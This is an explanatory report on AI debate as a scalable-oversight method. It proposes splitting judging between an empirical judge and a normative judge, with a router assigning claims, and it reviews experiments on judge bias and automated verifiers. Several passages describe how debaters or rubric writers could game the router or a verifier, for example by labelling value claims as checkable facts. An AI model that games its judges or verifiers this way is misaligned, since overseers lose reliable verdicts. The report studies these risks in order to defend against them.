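# Separate judges for factual and value claims in AI debate

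## What is AI debate, and what would a second judge do?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Developers then use the verdicts to train the debaters. Researchers class the method under "scalable oversight", which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgment.

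In the usual form of debate, a single judge rules on both the debaters' factual claims ("the drug lowers blood pressure") and their value claims ("a longer life is worth the side effects"). In a possible variant, an empirical judge would rule on the factual claims, a normative judge would rule on the value claims, and a person or a program would decide which claims go to which judge. No known published experiment has tested the whole arrangement. The relevant evidence comes from experiments with ordinary debate, AI training systems that send different claims to different checkers, the theory of group judgment, and courts and public agencies that have split questions in a similar way.

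### The debate game

The game comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. It has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

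"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of where to go on holiday. Of the two debaters, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge should not end the debate just because they feel certain, since stopping at Bob's first answer would have missed the passport problem, and stopping at Alice's objection would have missed the faster service. The debaters don't list every consideration, such as the beaches or the weather in February. They follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, and if both are strong players, the line they chose is evidence about all the lines they left out.

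All this depends on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent can expose any lie.

An arithmetic example in the same paper shows how a judge can rule on a claim far too large to check directly. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half again and Bob picks again. After about thirty rounds, a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract some counts and check whether that number is prime. The smaller claims an answer depends on are called its subclaims, or premises,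 and researchers call the repeated move from a claim to its subclaims recursion.

The theory treats the judge as a function *H* that takes a question and the debaters' statements and returns 1 (true) or 0 (false) in polynomial time. If only Alice speaks, her answer to a question *q* stands when there is some statement *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If Bob may reply, it stands when there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, best play by both sides gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge working alone can solve only the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. The proof assumes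 ideal debaters and a judge that is a fixed algorithm, so experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well enough.

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment in which the debaters disagreed only about a fact, namely which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a computer program that saw six of the image's pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, after each had committed to an answer.

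### One judge for everything

In this theory, *H* is a single function that returns an answer to every question it receives. Later work keeps this assumption. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human as a single oracle that the procedure can consult on any question and that returns answers with some randomness. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a new protocol for problems that break into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way, and prove that no other protocol that uses human judgments only as a black box can outperform it on such problems. Neither model distinguishes factual questions, such as one about a passport office, from value questions, such as what one person owes another.

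Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, object to the assumption on different grounds. They point out that current protocols depend on a single human being able to judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts will disagree on some subtasks. Their example is how relevant a given experiment is to deciding whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They still think breaking a question down is useful if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole. Their worry is about difficult judgment in general, and a dispute over values adds a further difficulty because the parties may agree on all the evidence and still disagree about who is entitled to decide.

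Irving and colleagues, who proposed AI debate, had doubts from the start about whether it would work for questions of value. They conceded that a reader could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still be sceptical about complex moral questions, and they wondered whether people can be argued out of moral sentiments that start out wrong. OpenAI's plain-language announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a debate as narrowing to "simpler and simpler factual disputes" and leaves value-laden questions to future tests.

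The holiday debate involves the traveller's preferences as well as facts about passports. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a version in which one debater says that Bali is far too hot and the other replies that the traveller would rather be too hot than too cold. A single judge can handle this easily because the judge is the traveller, deciding about their own holiday. However, most decisions that people might hand to powerful AI systems affect somebody other than the judge.

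### Empirical, normative, mixed and linking claims

This report uses an invented example from here on. Two debaters argue over whether a hospital should let an AI system rank emergency patients by urgency without a nurse's review. Suppose the system ranks 12 in every 1,000 patients too low, so they wait longer than they should, and nurses rank 15 in every 1,000 too low.

Claims about those two error rates are empirical. An empirical claim is about how things are, were or will be, and observation or measurement could in principle settle it. Forecasts and claims about causes therefore count as empirical. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about the risks of AI, separates present or past facts, forecasts, and evaluative premises, which judge the worth or morality of something. A two-judge debate only needs to separate evaluative premises from the other two categories.

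A normative claim is about what is good, acceptable or owed, or what ought to be done, such as "The hospital owes its patients a human decision." It is easy to confuse this with the claim that most patients want a human decision, which is empirical because a survey could settle it. Whether the hospital should give patients what they want is another normative question.

A mixed claim has a factual and a value component. Whether "the system is safe" depends on facts about how often the system makes mistakes and how badly they harm patients. It also depends on value judgments about how much harm is acceptable and whether the system should be compared with the hospital's nurses or held to a higher standard.

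The linking premise is the claim that a particular decision follows if the other premises hold. In the hospital debate, it might be "if the system is safe and faster than the nurses, the hospital should adopt it." People often leave this premise unstated. *Why They Disagree* represents the links between premises as operators, a kind of arrow, which is enough for mapping an argument. But in a debate, the link has to be a separate claim so that the other side can attack it. For example, someone who thinks the hospital owes its patients a human decision can accept that the system is safe and faster but still reject the linking premise.

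### The two-judge protocol

The arrangement has four steps.

1. **Break the question down.** The debaters set out the subclaims on which their answers depend, with the linking premise among them.
2. **Label each subclaim.** A router, which could be a person, a model or a fixed rule, marks every subclaim as empirical or normative.
3. **Let each judge rule on its own claims.** The empirical judge might be a statistician, or a mechanical check against the hospital's records, which goes by the name of verifier. The normative judge might be a panel of patients and staff. Each has the final word on the claims it receives and none on the others.
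4. **Combine the rulings.** A rule agreed in advance turns the verdicts into an answer to the main question.

In the notation of the original game, one function *H* judges every claim *s* and returns the verdict *H*(*s*). Adding a second judge replaces *H* with two functions, *H*ₑ for the empirical judge and *H*ₙ for the normative judge, and a router *r* that picks between them. The verdict on a claim is *H*ₑ(*s*) if *r*(*s*) is "empirical" and *H*ₙ(*s*) if *r*(*s*) is "normative". A combining rule *C* then turns the list of verdicts into a decision. A single judge also sorts and weighs claims, but without showing these steps. With two judges, *r* and *C* are separate steps whose results everyone can see, and a debater has reason to try to influence both.

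In the hospital example, the decision can depend on how the router labels a single claim. Suppose the records confirm the two error rates and show that the system is faster, and the panel finds no duty to provide a human decision and accepts the linking premise. The only claim left to judge is "the system is safe". If the router labels it empirical, it goes to the verifier, which compares 12 mistakes with 15, finds a fifth fewer, and passes the claim, so the hospital adopts the system. If the router labels it normative, it goes to the panel, whose members may think that 12 mistakes in 1,000 is too many for a machine, whatever the nurses' record is. In that case, the hospital turns the system down on the same evidence.

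A more careful router would split the claim before labelling it. The verifier would receive "the system ranks no more than 12 in 1,000 patients too low", and the panel would receive "12 in 1,000 is an acceptable rate". Splitting works when the factual part comes down to a number that everyone agrees to focus on. It works less well when the debaters disagree about which patients count as "too low", because the hospital must decide which delays matter before anyone can count them.

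The combining rule also has to keep the verdicts consistent. If the panel had found both that the hospital owes every patient a human decision and that safety and speed are enough for adoption, its verdicts would have contradicted each other. The rule would then need some way to send the matter back to the panel.

Adding judges is an old idea in AI debate. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges to counter judges' tendency to accept arguments that fit their prior beliefs. But each judge would still hear the whole debate, so a panel of ten statisticians would vote on value questions, such as what the hospital owes its patients, as well as factual ones.

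### Competence and legitimacy

One reason to divide the judging is that factual and value claims call for different kinds of competence. A fact-checker can be accurate about hospital records without being a moral authority, and a patients' advocate whom everyone trusts may misread a table of error rates. With two judges, the hospital can choose each for the kind of claim they will judge.

How much a second judge would help depends on whether good judging is a general skill. Irving and Askell list this among the questions they want to study through experiments. They note that expertise in one field often doesn't carry over to another, but that the ability to evaluate an argument might. If it does, a single well-chosen judge could follow the debaters on both statistics and ethics, and the competence argument for a second judge would be weak.

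The argument from legitimacy would still hold, because whose values count is a different question from who knows most. A hospital can look for a good empirical judge by testing candidates on questions with known answers, much as Irving and Askell propose for debate judges in general. There is no answer key for what a hospital owes its patients. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing about which actions are good or bad even with full information and unlimited time to think. The hospital must therefore choose its normative judge on other grounds, for example because the members of a panel will wait in the emergency room themselves, or because an elected body appointed them.

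*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate system with a configurable adjudicator, a language model that scores arguments under the logical and ethical standards the user selects. In the experiments, the adjudicator's value system determined the overall direction in which the debaters' beliefs moved. These results come from language models with one adjudicator, but they suggest that the person who sets the standard for value claims has a great deal of influence over how a debate comes out.

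The most competent judge of a claim can also be different from the most legitimate one. An emergency physician is competent to have a say in whether "12 in 1,000 is an acceptable rate", because she knows what happens to a patient whom the system ranks too low. But the patients bear the risk, so they have the more legitimate claim to decide. The panel could sensibly hear the physician as a witness, though this would give her some of the influence that the split was supposed to take away from experts.

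### The warning that facts and values are entangled

The most direct objection to the scheme predates every version of it. In 2019, Irving and Askell warned that human values are entangled with many facts about the world, and that the builders of machine-learning models cannot cleanly separate the two. Their example is a rule that refers to gender. Such a rule may express a value, but a machine can follow it only if it recognises gender correctly. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial gender classifiers, several of which misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. A machine that relied on such a classifier would treat the two groups very differently, even if the values behind its rule were unobjectionable.

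The same can happen in the emergency room. "Treat the sickest first" is a normative claim that nearly everyone accepts. To apply it, the system needs a measure of sickness, and if that measure doesn't account for how some patients describe their pain, the hospital will break its own rule without realizing it. A normative judge who approved the rule would not have approved what the system actually does.

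Irving and Askell were writing about a different task, teaching a model what people value by asking them large numbers of questions about which action or statement is better. "Better" in such questions covers both fact and value, and their examples of good statements range from "rain falls from clouds" to "many people dislike rain". In the same paper, they hope that a system could still separate the two to some extent, by treating books and web pages purely as information about the world and using human answers to tell good patterns from bad. Their warning therefore leaves room for sorting individual claims in a single argument, where debaters can rewrite a claim until most of it falls on one side. But it gives reason to expect that many claims will start out mixed, and that some will stay mixed after several rounds of rewriting. The two-judge protocol needs a procedure for mixed claims,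 because whoever labels such a claim decides which judge hears it.

### Tests and near misses

As of early December 2026, there is no known published test of the full protocol, with two competing debaters, subclaims labelled as factual or value claims, a separate judge for each kind and a rule for combining the verdicts. In recent experiments such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters argue over true and false statements before a single judge. Giovannelli and Kent's debate system comes closer in one respect, since its adjudicator scores logic and ethics independently. But the same adjudicator scores every argument on both and adds the scores using weights set by the user. Nobody sorts the claims into factual and value claims, and a high logic score can make up for a low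 ethics score.

The nearest published design is *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents. Its procedure breaks an argument into subclaims, gives each a type and sends it to the test for that type, which a program, a model or a person may carry out. The paper applies this to the argument that advertisements can deceive and so should not appear in children's programmes. It divides the argument into two empirical premises (some advertisements can deceive; children are vulnerable to deception), two causal ones (exposure can harm children; removing the advertisements would reduce the harm) and a normative one (protecting children outweighs the cost of removal). It also identifies an unstated linking premise, that society has a duty to protect children from deceptive persuasion, which it calls a "normative bridge" from evidence to policy.

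Debate plays a minor part in Chang and Chang's design. It is used only when a test has raised a serious problem and the stakes and budget justify the expense, so debaters don't compete over the labels from the start. Chang and Chang present the format as a specification, make no claim about its performance, and leave evaluation to future work. Their example shows that someone can sort a short policy argument by hand, but it doesn't show whether the sorting would remain reliable if two capable systems each stood to win by getting a premise in front of the more favourable judge.

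## What goes wrong when one judge hears both facts and values?

A second judge is worth adding only if a single judge makes errors that dividing the work would prevent. The hospital debate could produce two such errors. A nurse acting as judge might hear that the system makes 12 mistakes per 1,000 patients while nurses make 15, and decide that somebody must have miscounted. Her loyalty to her colleagues would have distorted her factual verdict. A judge without that loyalty might be so impressed by the figures that he approves the system, even though neither debater argued about whether the hospital owes its patients a human decision. He would then have settled a value question by default, on the strength of the factual case.

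Experiments with single judges provide a fair amount of evidence about bias in factual verdicts and much less about value questions.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied 68 people with strong beliefs about COVID-19, chosen from 650 candidates. Half held beliefs that matched the scientific consensus, and half were sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease, answering once before and once after hearing from AI advisers. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Researchers call this baseline consultancy.

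| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges, largely because the single adviser in consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

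Before any debate, the sceptics were only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges. If loyalty to a camp strongly distorted people's factual verdicts, the gap should have been much larger. The choice of claims may partly explain why it was small. For example, one claim in the paper is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which a firm believer in masks could get wrong. The researchers also sorted people by their beliefs about COVID-19 and did not measure their values. The results therefore show how people judge facts when they already hold related factual beliefs, which is only indirect evidence about values.

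### Confirmation bias and deference to machines

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two biases that could mislead a judge. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to undervalue the rest. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it.

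The COVID-19 consultancy sessions show signs of both confirmation bias and deference to a confident machine. When mainstream judges started with a wrong answer and the adviser argued for it, they corrected it in only 9.3% of 43 sessions. Either bias could explain that. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept it in only 39.5% of 76 sessions. Confirmation bias would have helped them keep the right answer, so deference is the likelier explanation. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all their debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions.

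Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people correctly believe that an AI model is usually right. They gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking with it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

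These participants had no stake in the answers. In a debate about a decision, the outcome a judge hopes for could have the same effect as a prior belief. A nurse who wants the hospital to reject the system might accept weak criticism of its error rate and look for flaws in good evidence in the system's favour. Recchia and colleagues say that a judge would ideally have no prior leaning and not know which side the AI system under evaluation favours. A single judge who has to decide whether the hospital adopts the system will at least know how the error rates bear on that decision.

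### When the judge is another AI system

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, repeated the comparison on less familiar subjects. Each of its 507 human participants took part in one of five versions of the experiment. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed might judge a debate on whether US policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market or only explored the idea. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

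Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more room to improve, which probably makes the final scores a fairer comparison than the gains. Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, they were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

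AI judges responded less predictably to debate. When the models were assigned no belief, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). This looks like confirmation bias, though the model may have just been following its instructions. Debate made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate when its assigned belief was false (3.5% to 20.2%).

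A hospital using a two-judge debate therefore couldn't make its empirical judge impartial just by limiting it to factual claims. The topics in this experiment were already factual, and some models still did worse after hearing both sides.

### Taking sides on contested questions

All of those experiments used claims with a known answer. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied questions on which people disagree. They assembled ten sets of questions on moral dilemmas, social norms, political controversies, personal tastes, ambiguous causes and unsolved scientific problems. Where they had data on how people answered, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% chose the same side.

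Five models responded in different roles to 100 political and social controversies, such as whether a US programme that protects some young immigrants from deportation is good for the country. As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they compared two short written answers and could declare a tie. In the debate condition, two copies of a model argued assigned sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The table gives the share of neutral responses.

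| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two written answers | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 37.5% |

The pattern was similar for one set of moral dilemmas, where GPT-4o was neutral 84% of the time as an answerer and 30% as a debate judge. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which became more neutral on some social norms after a debate. Every model in the table was also more neutral when judging a debate than when comparing two written answers. The debate itself may not explain this difference, because the prompts also differed, but much of the loss of neutrality seems to come from asking the model to compare two positions. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie.

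Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality isn't always right, and a hospital can't answer "debatable" when it has to adopt the system or reject it. How the models reached their decisions is more worrying. The judges were told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, which mostly describe a well-informed answer. In the transcripts the researchers read, judges gave more weight to the reasoning and presentation than to the position. They often chose whichever option saved more lives in moral dilemmas, and they favoured vegetarianism because of its health and environmental benefits. Those benefits are facts that someone could check, but whether they outweigh a family's traditions or the pleasure of eating meat is a value question. A judge who rewards the better-documented side can answer that question without anyone having argued it.

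Human judges may be open to the same influence, though the evidence is less direct. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, people who discussed their doubts about climate change with a language model became less sure of those doubts and more willing to make sacrifices for the climate. Roughly 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* found only small effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, in two experiments with 949 and 333 participants. Becoming more willing to make sacrifices can be reasonable, because someone who already cares about future generations should be willing to give up more on learning that the danger is real. An experiment to test whether facts had settled a value question by default would have to record people's values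 separately and check whether their decisions changed more than the facts and those values could justify.

### What a second judge would cure

Using separate judges would have changed nothing in the COVID-19 experiment, because its participants were already judging only factual claims, not what a government should do about masks or vaccines. They were still wrong about 30% of the time after a debate, and an empirical judge drawn from the same group would presumably make the same mistakes. The hospital would need someone with no stake in the outcome, or a verifier.

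But adding a second judge would allow blinding that is impossible with one. The empirical judge could rule on the claim "the system ranks no more than 12 in 1,000 patients too low" without knowing which debater relied on the claim or what decision depended on the answer. That might keep the nurse's loyalty from affecting the ruling. It would be difficult in practice, since anyone who works at the hospital could guess why the question had come up.

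The two-judge protocol deals more directly with value questions settled by default, because the debaters have to list the linking premise for the normative judge. Evidence that 12 is fewer than 15 then can't also establish that making fewer mistakes is enough to justify adoption. But much of this benefit comes from the list, and a single judge could also be required to give a verdict on every item. A separate normative judge would be somewhat less influenced by which side had just won the factual argument. If that judge were a language model, the results on contested questions suggest that it might still reward the better-presented case. And with either one judge or two, the duty to provide a human decision may never appear on the list if neither debater gains by mentioning it.

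### The case for one undivided judge

A judge who hears the whole argument can use values to decide which factual questions to ask. Someone who worries most about children would want to know how many of the 12 wrongly ranked patients are children. An empirical judge who receives only the claim about the overall rate has no reason to ask. How much evidence a judge should demand also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the figure of 12 comes from a small trial, a single judge can insist on a larger trial because a patient ranked too low might die. With two judges, somebody has to tell the empirical judge how much certainty the decision needs, and that is partly a value judgment.

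A single judge can also use what they learn about a debater from one claim when weighing another. If one side misquotes the hospital's records, the judge has good reason to be wary of its claims about what patients were promised. Two judges who each see half the case could miss the connection. With one judge, debaters also can't gain anything by arguing over which judge should hear a claim.

Better debate or better judging might also fix many of the errors in these experiments. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about the same amount. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that, on logic problems with a Gemini model, accuracy was 10.8 points higher with debate than with consultancy. More judges of the same kind can help as well. In the October 2026 study, the accuracy of majority votes among several people rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people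 discuss the case after the debate added nothing. Among AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but it didn't help panels made up of copies of one model. A hospital could adopt any of these measures, or give its judge a few independent fact-checks, without dividing the case.

Debate can also make a judge worse when both sides share a mistake. In a coding test by Elasky and Nakasako, two debaters each defended their own solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were correct only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right. A verifier that ran the code could catch the error, even with a single judge. But if both debaters in the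 hospital case assume that fewer mistakes are all that matters, there is no equivalent test to run, and a judge has to notice that patients might want something else.

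## Who decides which judge hears a claim?

In the hospital debate, whether the hospital adopts the system can depend on how the router labels the claim "the system is safe", so choosing the router may matter as much as choosing either judge.

The debater who makes a claim could label it as factual or value-based, or a separate model could. The designers could instead write the labels before the debate starts, or test how reliable the judges are and transfer claims when the risk of error is high. They could also keep value questions out of the debate, so that it needs only one judge. Researchers have built working systems for all of these except the last, which has only been proposed.

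Most of these systems grade the output of AI models, and none is a debate with two judges. They sort by whether a mechanical check can settle something, which isn't the same as sorting facts from values. For example, "The delay caused this patient's death" is an empirical claim, but no program can look up the answer. A two-judge debate would send it to the empirical judge, who might be a physician. A system that sorts by checkability would send it to a model that uses judgment, along with questions of taste. Experiments with these systems can therefore teach us about routing and the effects of routing errors, but not about how well anyone separates facts from values.

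### Two ways to misroute a claim

A router can send a normative claim to the empirical judge, or an empirical claim to the normative judge.

If the verifier receives the claim "12 in 1,000 is an acceptable rate", it can only compare the figure with the hospital's records. The nurses' rate there is 15 in 1,000, so the verifier passes the claim. The patients' panel never hears it, though its members might have insisted on a rate of 5.

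Now suppose the panel receives the claim "the system ranks no more than 12 in 1,000 patients too low". Its members may vote on whether they trust the company that supplied the figure. If they wrongly reject the claim, the hospital keeps its nurses, who will rank about 150 more of its 50,000 emergency patients too low each year than the system would. If the true rate is 20 in 1,000 but a persuasive debater convinces the panel that it is 12, the hospital adopts the system, which will rank about 250 more patients too low each year than the nurses would.

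Someone would probably notice the panel's factual mistake, because the hospital's later records would show the true rate. The verifier's mistake would be much harder to notice, because the records would keep showing the promised rate of 12 in 1,000 and would not show that the panel would have refused it.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of how language models sort rules, calls a similar pair of errors over-claiming and under-claiming. A model over-claims when it labels a rule that needs judgment as mechanically checkable, and under-claims when it does the reverse. The study covered regulatory text and rules for AI agents, and every model shifted towards over-claiming on the agent rules. The paper considers this the unsafe direction because a program that monitors an agent acts on the label without human review.

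The same paper distinguishes the verdict on a rule, which depends on the case and may be uncertain, from the kind of rule it is, which stays the same across cases. If this also holds for claims in a debate, a router can label "12 in 1,000 is an acceptable rate" as a value claim without knowing whether the rate is acceptable.

When the label is uncertain, the router can weigh the two possible errors against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is normative, *c*ₙ how bad it is to send a normative claim to the empirical judge, and *c*ₑ how bad it is to send an empirical claim to the normative judge. The normative judge is the better choice when *p* is greater than *c*ₑ / (*c*ₑ + *c*ₙ). If the hospital considers it four times as bad for a normative claim to bypass the panel as for an empirical claim to reach it, the panel should hear any claim with more than a 20% chance of being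 normative. The figure of four is itself a value judgment, so someone with the authority to make it has to do so before routing starts.

### Letting the claimant propose the label

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe Sauron, a system that checks whether an AI agent has done the work it was given. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has finished. Sauron then checks 30 criteria, such as whether the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data. It proceeds as follows:

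1. An investigator, which is a language model, searches the agent's activity log and the files it left behind.
2. The investigator proposes a claim, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000". It attaches one of twelve evidence types, here a match with a stored value, and says where the evidence is.
3. A separate verifier fetches the evidence. It rejects the claim if it can't find the source or if the location doesn't suit the evidence type.
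4. If the type allows a mechanical check, a program compares the claim with the source. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the cited material.
5. The investigator learns why a claim failed and can submit a revised version.
6. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, which stands only if verified claims support it. Criteria still unresolved when the budget runs out count as unmet, with a note that evidence is missing.

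The investigator chooses each claim's type, but this gives it limited power. A mechanical check verifies a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact the program tested. If the investigator adds that the user set the goal because of rising house prices, a matching figure of $20,000 is no longer enough, and a model has to read the source. A two-judge debate could use the same safeguard. A debater could propose the label "empirical" for "the system is safe", but the verifier would reject the claim because it goes beyond the records.

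Sauron scored 0.96 on F1 across 2,586 criteria that people had already graded, while the best rival scored 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here combines how many unmet criteria a checker catches with how often it is right when it reports one. In a smaller test, Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of the system. Removing all claim verification lowered the score by 0.03. Sending the exact claims to a model instead of a program made almost no difference, because there were few of them and the model handled them well.

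The label mattered little in that test because both of Sauron's checkers assess whether the source supports the claim. A verifier and a patients' panel would answer different questions about "the system is safe", so the label would matter much more. The investigator also has no stake in the verdict, whereas a debater is rewarded for winning and may choose whichever label helps. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish whether Sauron would withstand AI systems trained to exploit it.

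In their review of its errors, Sauron disagreed with the human graders on 65 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about what the evidence showed. The hospital could have the same difficulty with "ranks patients too low", even if both debaters accept every entry in the records.

### Giving the job to a separate model

A router with no stake in the outcome would avoid the problem of the debater's incentives. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) builds such a router into RewardAgent, a system that scores language models' answers for use in training. Developers often use scoring models trained on human preferences, but these tend to favour long, polished answers, even when the answers contain errors. RewardAgent adds two checks to a preference model.

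The router is a language model that reads the user's instruction and a short description of each check. It can choose one check, both or neither. The factuality check takes two answers, finds where their claims conflict, gathers evidence from a search engine or from a model's own knowledge, and scores both answers. The other check looks for firm requirements in the instruction, such as a word limit, then writes and runs a short program to test each one. A final component adds everything up:

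total score = λ × preference score + the sum of *w*ᵢ × score on check *i*

In the experiments, λ and all the weights *w*ᵢ were 1.

Peng and colleagues tested how much the router's mistakes affected accuracy by comparing the router with ideal routing, in which they chose the appropriate check for each test themselves. The table shows how often RewardAgent picked the better of two answers.

| Model running RewardAgent | Test | Router chooses | Ideal routing |
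|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench (factual errors in chat) | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench (knowledge) | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | IFBench (following requirements) | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | IFBench | 66.9% | 68.5% |

With GPT-4o mini, ideal routing scored only 2 to 4 points higher than the ordinary version. With the weaker Llama model, it scored 20 points higher on JudgeBench, where the ordinary version did little better than chance. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably route more accurately. But the results show that good checks are of limited use if the router doesn't send them the right cases.

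RewardAgent's router isn't given the answers, so their wording can't influence which checks it chooses. A debate router does have to read each subclaim to label it, but it could do so without information about which debater made the claim or which side the claim helps.

Routing mistakes would also do more harm in a two-judge debate. RewardAgent's preference model scores every answer, whatever the router decides, so a routing error can leave out a useful check but not the preference model's score. In the hospital debate, a wrong label would take the claim away from the judge who should have decided it.

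### Writing the labels in advance

Another way to keep debaters from influencing labels is to settle them before anyone has taken a side. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did something similar at Huawei when they trained a model to answer questions about images. Their method, RLR³, has four steps:

1. Several AI models each write a list of scoring criteria for a question. A further step merges the lists and keeps the criteria that most of the models proposed.
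2. Each criterion has a tag. The tag either names a program that can check the criterion, such as one that compares times, or is empty.
3. If the tag names a program, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two.
4. If the tag is empty, a language model compares the answer with a reference text and gives it no credit, half credit or full credit.

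Yu and colleagues anticipated that whoever writes a criterion could abuse the tags by making a complicated judgment look checkable. A model would judge whether the criterion was met, and a program would only confirm that the model's output was "true". Their example is the criterion that an answer correctly describes a man as wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. RLR³ prevents this by requiring the program to check a value taken from the answer being graded, not a judgment made by the model that reads it. The hospital would need the same rule, because an entry like "system safe: yes" in its records depends on somebody's judgment of what counts as safe, even though it looks like something a verifier could look up.

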